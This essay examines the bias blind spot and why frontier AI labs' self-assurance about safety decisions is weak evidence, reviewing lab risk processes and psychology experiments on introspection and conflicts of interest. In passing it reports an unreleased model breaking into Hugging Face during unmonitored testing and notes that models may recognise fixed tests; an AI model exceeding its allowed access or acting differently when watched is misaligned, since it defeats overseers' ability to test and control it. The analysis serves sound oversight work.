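# Bias blind spots and AI lab safety decisions: why self-assurance is weak evidence and what could replace it

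## How labs judge that a model is safe enough, and what certifying that judgment requires

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people's judgments more than in one's own. It matters for AI safety because a small number of people at a few companies decide whether a new AI model is safe enough to use. These companies, called frontier labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the people who decide own stock in their lab, and most work among colleagues who share its outlook. If asked whether any of this affects how they read the evidence, they can look inward and sincerely answer that it does not. How much that answer should reassure anyone depends on psychology and on how much of the decision rests on judgment, and a good deal of it does.

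### From test results to a signature

A lab judges several times whether the same model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for the research stage, alignment tests (checks that the model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model, and protection against misuse once customers have it. Some models never reach customers. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

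Before a release, staff run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment in high-stakes settings. Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a lab's policy calls for stronger safeguards or fuller analysis. OpenAI's two thresholds are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is deployed, and requires them during development too for a Critical model.

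Thresholds describe what a model might do in the world, and few tests measure this directly. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

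Someone has to interpret the evaluation results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's evaluations as proxies, with performance levels fixed beforehand. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but meeting the preset level does not establish that it has. Staff also consider attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour, consultations, and costly third-party tests. The final decision reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes holistic assessments that explicitly determine whether a risk is acceptable. Evidence about alignment is no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each fall short. For example, a model may recognise that it is in a fixed test.

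OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that applying a safety threshold requires interpretation. A model meets the Critical threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Evaluators must judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and stated in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

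In such cases, it helps that OpenAI has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not show that they were under it. This shifts the burden of proof, but a person must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to rule the capability out, and that person knows roughly what the company stands to lose with each answer. After the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% and describes a pause of about two weeks in one kind of training. The same article also describes a case where OpenAI was less cautious, in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki,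 nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. This error does not prove bias, because people with nothing at stake also underestimate things.

The lab then makes its case in a written risk report, which argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. The report sets out the threats considered, the evaluation results, the safeguards, an overall risk level, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Risk reports resemble the safety cases used in older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward)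 continues, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

A risk report summarizes a lot of messy evidence in a word or two. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reviewed the reasoning claim by claim. By his account, the claims together pointed to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. One claim was that little harm should be expected from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz thought this was probably true but found the arguments for it weak and based mostly on the company's experience so far.

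The threshold for automated research requires the same sort of estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI help makes Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company does not yet believe it doubles the speed. Outsiders may not be able to check such an estimate from the published text alone. When the evaluation group METR examined the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also used five passages left out of the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

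The last step is formal approval. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment to allow. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after that approval. They must also approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. The company records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what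 could overturn that finding.

Outsiders have limited means of checking a lab's safety judgments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". It adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

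### Conflict of interest without corruption

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as stock or loyalty, could distort a judgment that others trust a person to make, even if it never does. Anthropic's policy bars people who conduct an external review of a risk report, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there. The policy has no equivalent rule for the experts who draft the report or the two officers who approve it, and such a rule would disqualify almost every employee.

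A conflict of interest can lead an official to act dishonestly or bias their judgment without their noticing. Suppose that a model scores just below the alarming level on a test, and a note in the file gives reason to suspect that the testers failed to draw out its full ability. A corrupt official sees that the true ability is probably higher and signs anyway, perhaps after removing the note. An official with an unnoticed bias reads the whole file, finds the note a little less persuasive than a stranger would, and signs in good faith. Psychologists call this second case motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

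Remedies for corruption do little against unnoticed bias. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and updates its board on such reports every quarter. A colleague who knows about the lost note can use that channel. Nobody can use it to report that an honest person gave a caveat too little weight, because that breaches no policy. Audits against deception have a similar limit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A lab might pass that test and still have biased judgment, since people can be biased without deceiving anyone. Auditors who independently rework the company's reasoning, as the same proposal envisages, would have a better chance of finding the bias.

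Self-assurance means relying on decision-makers' own word that their judgment is sound and uninfluenced. The case against it concerns only bias they don't notice, so it holds even if everyone at a lab is honest.

### What it takes to certify a judgment

To certify a judgment is to give evidence that would probably have looked different had the judgment been biased. A smoke alarm that sounds in 95% of fires and also on 90% of ordinary evenings is a poor guide to fires, however faithfully it sounds. The same holds for statements, and a likelihood ratio expresses how poor the guide is. For the statement "I was not influenced", the ratio is

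$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{unbiased judge})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{biased judge})}$$

By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears the statement should multiply the odds that the judge is unbiased by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means that biased and unbiased judges make the statement equally often, so hearing it leaves those odds unchanged.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Take 200 safety officials, half of them biased, so that the chance of bias in any one of them is 50% at the start. Ask them all whether their stock or their loyalties influenced them. Of the 100 unbiased officials, 95 say that they were not influenced. Of the 100 biased officials, 90 say the same, and they mean it. The listener now has 185 reassuring statements, of which 90 come from biased people:

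$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{statement}) = \frac{90}{90 + 95} \approx 0.49$$

The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the chance of bias falls from 50% to about 49%. The change is small from other starting points too. A listener who began at 10% would end at about 9.5%.

With these figures, an admission carries more information than a denial. Ten biased officials and five unbiased ones admit influence, so the chance that a person who admits it is biased is 10 in 15, or 67%. Suppose that ten colleagues are either all biased or all unbiased, and that they answer independently. Even ten denials would lower the chance of bias only from 50% to about 37%. Colleagues at one company hear the same arguments, so their answers are unlikely to be independent, and the true drop would probably be smaller.

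With different invented numbers, the denials would be useful. Suppose only 30 of the 100 biased officials said that they were not influenced, because the other 70 had noticed the influence and admitted it. The ratio would then be above 3, and a denial would lower the chance that an official was biased from 50% to 24%. The value of self-assurance as evidence therefore depends on how often biased people notice their bias and say so.

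Labs already produce some evidence that is stronger than a denial of bias, such as a verdict that goes against the judge's interest. A person leaning towards release is less likely to reach such a verdict. OpenAI's finding on Astra is partly of this kind, although announcing a dangerous capability also advertises a strong model.

### The argument, step by step

The case against relying on self-assurance runs as follows.

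1. Financial stakes and loyalties shift people's judgment, particularly where the evidence is ambiguous.
2. The people whose judgment has shifted usually do not notice.
3. Their reports of being uninfluenced therefore sound much like the reports of unbiased people, and discriminate poorly between the two.
4. Assurance that a safety judgment is sound must therefore come from somewhere other than the judge's own word.

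The claims that stakes shift judgment and that people miss the shift are empirical, and either could be false or only partly true. If stakes moved judgment very little, there would be little bias to detect and the quality of the reports would hardly matter. The argument also depends on the word "usually", as the example with 30 denials shows. Finally, the conclusion requires that some other source of assurance discriminate better. An outside reviewer's signature also has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the reviewer would have signed whatever the report contained.

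The argument also doesn't apply to the parts of a safety decision that other people can check for themselves. Readers need to take less on trust when a risk report lays out its data and inferences than when it offers only a conclusion. They rely on the lab's self-assurance only for the remaining judgments about how much weight a caveat deserved, whether the experience so far was reassuring enough, and whether "low" was the right word for the risk.

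A biased judgment can still be correct. An official whose stock inclines him towards release may approve a model that is safe, and having no stake would not guarantee that he caught a dangerous one. thezvi, who is critical of much of Anthropic's reasoning, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release and when. He could be right even if everyone who signed off on those decisions was biased.

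## Why people who look inward do not find their own bias

The case against self-assurance depends on biased people usually failing to notice their bias. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s, and the evidence has recently become more mixed. The bias blind spot helps to explain why people deny bias so confidently, but the case does not depend on it.

### How an honest search comes up empty

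The honest official who holds stock in his lab does not notice when he gives the note about inadequate testing too little weight. He thinks something like "testers say this about every model", which may be true, and reads on. When a colleague later asks whether the stock affected him, he searches his memory for a wish to go easy on the model or a decision to discount the note, and finds neither. He may well remember trying to be fair. He concludes that he was objective and tells his colleague so.

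His mistake is to conclude that he was objective because he found no bias when he searched his memory. That is good evidence only if bias usually leaves a memory. In their review *Self-Knowledge* (2004), Wilson and Dunn argue that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they suppress unwelcome thoughts. If they are right, the official would gain little by being more honest with himself.

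He would not accept the same defence from a colleague. He cannot look into her mind, so he judges her by what he can see: she owns stock and approved the model. The psychologist Emily Pronin calls this the introspection illusion. People treat their own inner search for bias as conclusive but judge others by what they do. Her chapter of that name in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (Zanna, 2009) adds that people neglect their own behaviour when they judge themselves, and that they value their own introspections above other people's even when they can hear what the others were thinking. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), trace part of the asymmetry to the fact that other people's judgments sometimes differ from one's own. Someone who believes he sees the evidence as it is will suspect that anyone who reads it differently has a distorted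 view.

Two experiments in Pronin's chapter suggest that people look inward for traces of bias and report what they find. In one, Californian students read ballot initiatives with no obvious partisan slant, which the researchers had randomly labelled as Democratic or Republican. The students wrote down their thoughts and then chose how to vote. The labels strongly influenced the votes, and students who had consciously thought about their party's position were more likely to admit the influence.

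In the other experiment, students considered a supposed plan to deduct 20% from the score of every university applicant from the northeastern United States. The plan irritated students from the Northeast, who took their irritation as a sign of bias. The researchers had printed the materials on purple paper, and they told some students that the colour had been annoying people. Northeasterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than Northeasterners who did not. Yet 91% of all the students opposed the plan, and Northeasterners opposed it no more often than the rest. The irritation therefore corresponded to no visible difference in their verdicts, and a remark about the paper was enough to make them discount it as a sign of bias.

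### Misreporting the causes of a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give the classic evidence that people miss influences on their own judgments. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

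In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average the pairs doubled the frequency of the prompted answers, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports did not match the pairs' likely effect. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others up to 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

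Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited his hint. Everyone who had also seen a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord that Maier had shown to be useless, said the decoy had helped and the real hint had not.

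Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking themselves what could plausibly have caused it. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. This theory is harder to apply to AI labs, because stock is both noticeable and a very plausible cause of bias. One might expect officials to blame their stock even when it had no effect. However, they can always cite a more respectable cause, the evidence in the file. People also seem to exempt themselves from their own theories about money. Doctors, for instance, tend to think that industry gifts sway other doctors but not themselves.

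These studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life because Nisbett and Wilson, as they acknowledge, deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to misreport. But most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and they found the position effect by accident while trying to manipulate the smell of the clothes.

People can also give convincing reasons for a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps, and no more than about 26% even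 counting suspicions they voiced later. In the remaining swaps, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

An official would notice if somebody replaced his refusal with an approval, so the finding does not apply directly. But it does show that people can give sincere, specific reasons after the fact. A fluent explanation of why a caveat deserved little weight is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason caused the decision.

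### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross named the blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In surveys for the first of its three studies, 24 Stanford students rated their own susceptibility to eight biases at 5.31 on average on a nine-point scale, and the average American's at 6.75. When another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85) and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases individually. These students did not rate themselves as less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, all of which are easy to notice in oneself.

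A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport followed up that contrast. They rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, and almost equally susceptible to biases that people do come to notice. This is what the introspection illusion predicts. But the biases that people rarely notice also tended to be the embarrassing ones, so vanity could explain part of the result.

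The researchers then tried to make admitting bias easy. They had 91 students rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how accurate their own ratings were. Of the 79, only 19 (24%) said they had been too generous to themselves, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

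In the last study, Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a supposed test of social intelligence and randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the higher score thought the test was more valid. Students in those pairs rated the influence of their partner's score on the partner's verdict at 4.30 out of 7 and the influence of their own score on their own verdict at 3.57, so they did acknowledge some influence on themselves. The gap came mostly from students who were told they had done well, who saw much more bias in their partner's complaints about the test than in their own praise of it. When the researchers asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead, the difference was not statistically significant.

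These were small studies, but the main result has held up. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a preregistered study of 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves less biased than others by 1.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), against 0.86 in the original. They also rated themselves less prone to failings such as procrastination, by a smaller 0.34 standard deviations. The original study probably missed this second gap because its sample was small. When asked about their self-ratings, only 18% of the 621 people in the largest sample admitted bias. The original figure was 24%, but the two are not directly comparable because Chandrashekar and colleagues included people who had not rated themselves flatteringly.

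### What a better-than-average rating proves

None of this shows that any particular person is biased. About half the members of any group are less biased than its median member, and they are right if they say so. If "average" means the mean, a few extremely biased people could raise it enough that well over half the group are less biased than average.

Suppose that the 91 Stanford students were a fair sample of their university, and that each compared themselves with the median student. Then at most about 45 of them could be better than the median, so at least 34 of the 79 who claimed to be were wrong. We can't tell from the ratings which students were wrong. Some of the 60 who denied having flattered themselves were therefore correct, and the 24% who admitted it should not be treated as the share of biased people who notice their bias. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), who built a scale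 to measure the blind spot, found that only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than average. If those adults had the median in mind, hundreds of them must have been wrong and hundreds right.

An official who rates himself less biased than his colleagues has therefore given hardly any sign either way.

### Judging by behaviour, and teaching people about the illusion

The surveys show a gap but reveal little about how people arrive at their ratings. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler studied what evidence people use when they rate bias. According to Pronin's chapter, they gave every test-taker a low score on a social intelligence test and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. The test-takers then rated the test and their own bias. Observers saw the scores and the ratings, and half of them also heard the recorded thoughts.

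The more harshly a test-taker had rated the test, the more bias the observers saw, with a correlation of 0.48. Test-takers' ratings of their own bias were not significantly related to how harsh they had been (0.17). A similar experiment on flattering self-ratings gave correlations of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people who had rated themselves. Hearing recordings of the test-takers' thoughts made no difference to the observers' judgments, although most observers considered the recordings genuine. They lost little by ignoring the recordings, because only three of the 27 test-takers had voiced any suspicion that they might be biased.

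Observers could still be wrong about an individual. The scores were invented, so the test's harshest critics had a point, whatever their motives.

The same researchers tested whether a lesson on unconscious influence would reduce the blind spot. Some students read a short article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about how cues outside awareness guide behaviour and why introspection misses them. Others read an unrelated scientific article. Then, in what they believed was a separate experiment, all the students rated their susceptibility to various biases relative to their classmates. Only those who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot.

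This is encouraging, but the experiment measured what the students said about themselves, not whether their judgments became less biased or whether the more biased students had learned to recognise their bias. If the lesson makes biased and unbiased officials equally modest, their statements still will not help anyone tell them apart. General knowledge of psychology may not even make people more modest. In one of Chandrashekar and colleagues' samples, 45 Hong Kong students on a social psychology course already knew about biases in judgment but still rated themselves 0.68 standard deviations less susceptible to them than the average student.

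### Whether intelligence or expertise helps

People at frontier labs are clever and technically skilled, but there is little evidence that this helps them see their own bias. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots. The size of the blind spot was mostly unrelated to performance on tests of actual bias. Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation between blind spot size and verbal test scores, while people with higher mathematics scores had slightly smaller blind spots. Both teams relied on self-reported test scores.

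*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) measured ability directly in two experiments with 1,057 people. More able people again tended to have larger blind spots, though the correlation was only 0.20 in each experiment. In the second experiment, more able people showed less bias on three of six tasks, including one on anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), but this did not account for their larger blind spots. Intelligence may therefore protect people from some errors without helping them recognise the errors they still make.

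Expertise has not reliably protected people from bias either. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, manipulated asking prices affected estate agents' valuations of houses as much as undergraduates'. Mandel and colleagues also cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among their peers but much less so in their own work.

The same experiments tested why the blind spot exists. Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation that people who show it strongly really are less biased. They found only slightly more support for the introspection illusion. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on what anyone was thinking, even when judging themselves. The tendency to introspect more about oneself than about others explained about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

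Mandel and colleagues favoured the explanation that the blind spot comes largely from the wording of the surveys. Participants typically read that psychologists have found some bias in people, and are then asked how far the average person shows it. They reasonably repeat what they have just read. They are given no such information about themselves, so their self-ratings are free to vary. As this account predicts, self-ratings varied more, and in the first experiment 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale while only 50% rated themselves above it. The account also fits an odd result in the 2002 surveys, where students rated their own parents about as favourably as themselves.

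This is a serious challenge to the surveys, but the test has two weaknesses. A blind spot of any size, whatever its cause, would lead more people to rate others above the midpoint. And the evidence against the introspection illusion came from asking people how they had reached their ratings, itself an introspective report. Survey wording also cannot easily explain why observers tracked a test-taker's behaviour when the test-taker did not. More importantly for safety decisions, the shoppers would still have missed the effect of position on their choice even if the wording caused the whole gap between self and others.

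### When people do know their own minds

The strongest objection to this is that people are sometimes quite good at reporting how they decide. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that psychologists had been too quick to dismiss verbal reports as a single discredited method. They held that people can accurately report information they are attending to, so researchers can learn a lot from someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem or recalls the steps straight afterwards. Reports become unreliable when a question asks about something the person never attended to, such as the cause of a preference, because the person then has to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon would therefore expect the shoppers to fail, but would not conclude that introspection in general is worthless.

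*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, likewise argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper may be right that the last pair felt silkier but not know that its position made it feel that way. This answers the charge that introspection is untrustworthy in general. It does little to support an official's self-assurance, because the official is being asked whether something caused the evidence to look as it did.

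*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices. In each of three studies, about 300 Americans each made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, with nine features of each option listed in a table. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices to find the weights people had used, and correlated these with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in the study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

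People might have inferred their weights afterwards from their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who had made the choices evidently knew something that observers couldn't learn from the choices alone, most likely through introspection. They were less good at describing the rule they had used to combine the features. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

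Another team led by Adam Morris has tested whether people know that they are biased, which is different from knowing how much they care about kitchens. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 classic biases, including anchoring and the halo effect (letting one good quality colour the judgment of others). Participants then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many people were almost perfectly accurate. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that people cannot see their own bias, and it rules out the extreme version of that claim.

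A rough calculation shows what such correlations would be worth to someone relying on a denial. Call people biased if the influence on them was above the median, and call a report reassuring if it admits less influence than the median report. If reports and actual influence follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{reassuring} \mid \text{unbiased}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

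This comes to about 0.60 when $r$ is 0.3 and 0.65 when it is 0.45. The corresponding figures for biased people are 0.40 and 0.35, so the likelihood ratio is between about 1.5 and 1.9. A reassuring report would lower the chance of bias from 50% to between 35% and 40%. Such a report is much more informative than in the invented example of officials who nearly all deny influence, but more than one in three reassuring reports would still come from a biased person.

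### Which case a safety judgment resembles

People report an influence on their decisions most accurately when it is in plain view, when they attend to it while deciding, and when someone asks them soon afterwards how much it mattered. The home-rental experiment met all these conditions. Participants were also told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they had no reason to hide a preference for large kitchens. Morris and colleagues warn that people may have less insight when options are not laid out in tables, and that in social choices they may be motivated to stay ignorant of their biases. People misreport an influence more often when it works by changing how something else looks, as the position of the stockings apparently did.

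Parts of a safety judgment resemble the judgments about homes. An official can probably say correctly that he gave more weight to attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour than to an automated test, particularly if he kept notes. His stock is different because he did not set out to weigh it. If it affects him, it does so by making a caveat look weaker, and he will then accurately report that he gave the caveat little weight because it looked weak. Thinking aloud might not help, since very few of the test-takers who did so voiced any suspicion of bias. He also decides over weeks, on evidence that differs each time, and he could lose his credibility and his part in the decision if he admitted that the stock had influenced him.

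None of these experiments tested people judging the safety of a product while holding stock in the company that made it. But officials with a fortune at stake are probably no better at spotting its influence than volunteers with nothing at stake. A lab would probably learn more by asking officials how much weight they gave each piece of evidence than by asking whether their stock influenced them. They have a fair chance of reporting the weights correctly, and someone who doesn't hold the stock can then check whether those weights are reasonable.

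## How a financial stake changes an honest judgment

A financial stake can affect a safety judgment well before anyone announces it. Without intending to, an official may skim an inconvenient result, demand more proof of it, interpret its ambiguities favorably, or forget it by the time he signs off. Economists and psychologists have studied this by giving people a reason to prefer one answer and then testing whether they come to believe it.

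### From the payment to the verdict

People who stand to gain from one answer seem to give less weight to evidence against it. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) paid advisers a commission for recommending a particular gamble and showed them a clue about its quality. When the clue went against the commission, the advisers' later estimates of quality stayed closer to what would have been correct without the clue.

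A stake can also change how much proof a person demands, even when it doesn't change how they read the evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 75% chance that the testers have underestimated a model. He holds the model back if he acts on anything above 50%, but releases it if he wants 80% certainty before he accepts such unwelcome news.

Something like this may have happened in the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). The participants were 139 auditors, all from one Big Four accounting firm, who read five hypothetical cases. Half were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an investor who might buy into it. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21%. The auditors also had to work out the correct figures themselves,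 and these differed in the same direction, but not significantly. A stake may therefore affect the figures people accept from others more than the figures they would produce themselves, although this one experiment cannot establish that.

The researchers had chosen cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company paid $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million, and recorded the $212 million difference as goodwill, an intangible asset. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the team might earn, and an auditor can be optimistic or pessimistic about that without breaking a rule. Despite this ambiguity, even the company's own auditors rejected its accounts 71% of the time.

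Memory can add to the bias later. Moore and colleagues suggest that after a person has argued for one side, those arguments come to mind more easily when he tries to be neutral. An official who has spent a month answering objections to a release will probably remember his answers better than the objections.

None of these steps feels like taking a bribe. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain such unnoticed compromise with an account they call "moral seduction".

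### Valuing a company for one side

The auditors gave opinions that their supposed clients would see, so they may have said what was expected of them. The second experiment in Moore and colleagues' paper separates what people say from what they believe. It put 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company, E-Settle, which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. The buyers and sellers first stated what they thought it was worth, and their agents endorsed or revised these figures. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents were asked to make this figure impartial, and they earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' valuation.

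Agents had nothing to gain by shading this private figure and $3 to lose. Yet the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages lie outside the range that earned the bonus. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their biased valuations. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said in public. The same pressure could affect a lab official, who has often told colleagues what he thinks of a model long before he signs anything.

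The agents admitted they were biased but underestimated by how much. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 10 (powerful bias), they rated the effect of their role at 4.6 on average. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million, so correcting for all the bias the agents saw would have left most of the gap in place. Agents could also bet on their own accuracy, and those whose figures were closer to the professors' were no more likely to do so.

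The effect of money is less clear. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus an amount that depended on the sale price, or $3 plus up to $10 that their client could award them afterwards. These schemes made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on the flat fee were biased too. Moore and colleagues infer that answering to a client mattered more than pay. However, they had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. In their third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides' private valuations still differed by $5.2 million. So people can come to favour a side sincerely when they gain nothing by it, but we can learn little from these experiments about what a larger payment would add.

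### Seeing the commission before or after the evidence

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers had no client sitting next to them, so the effect of money is easier to see. They chose between two gambles for a stranger. Gamble A paid $2 with probability 0.6. A coin toss that the adviser did not see decided whether gamble B was good, paying $2 with probability 0.8, or bad, with probability 0.4. Each gamble was an urn of five balls, each worth $2 or nothing, and the researchers showed the adviser one ball drawn from B. They also offered the adviser 15 cents for recommending one particular gamble.

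Suppose that the commission is on B and the ball is worth nothing. Three of the five balls in a bad B are worthless, but only one of the five in a good B, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{worthless ball}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

B now pays $2 with probability $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, so it is worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. The adviser should recommend A and give up the commission, but he can easily tell himself that one ball doesn't prove much.

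In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 299 advisers to see either the commission or the ball first. All of them knew both before making a recommendation. Among the 213 whose commission conflicted with the evidence, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the gamble that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. The order made no significant difference when the commission and the evidence agreed (89% and 86%). *Bribing the Self* (2020), an earlier paper by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia with Gneezy and van Veldhuizen, also found that the order of information affects advice in this kind of game.

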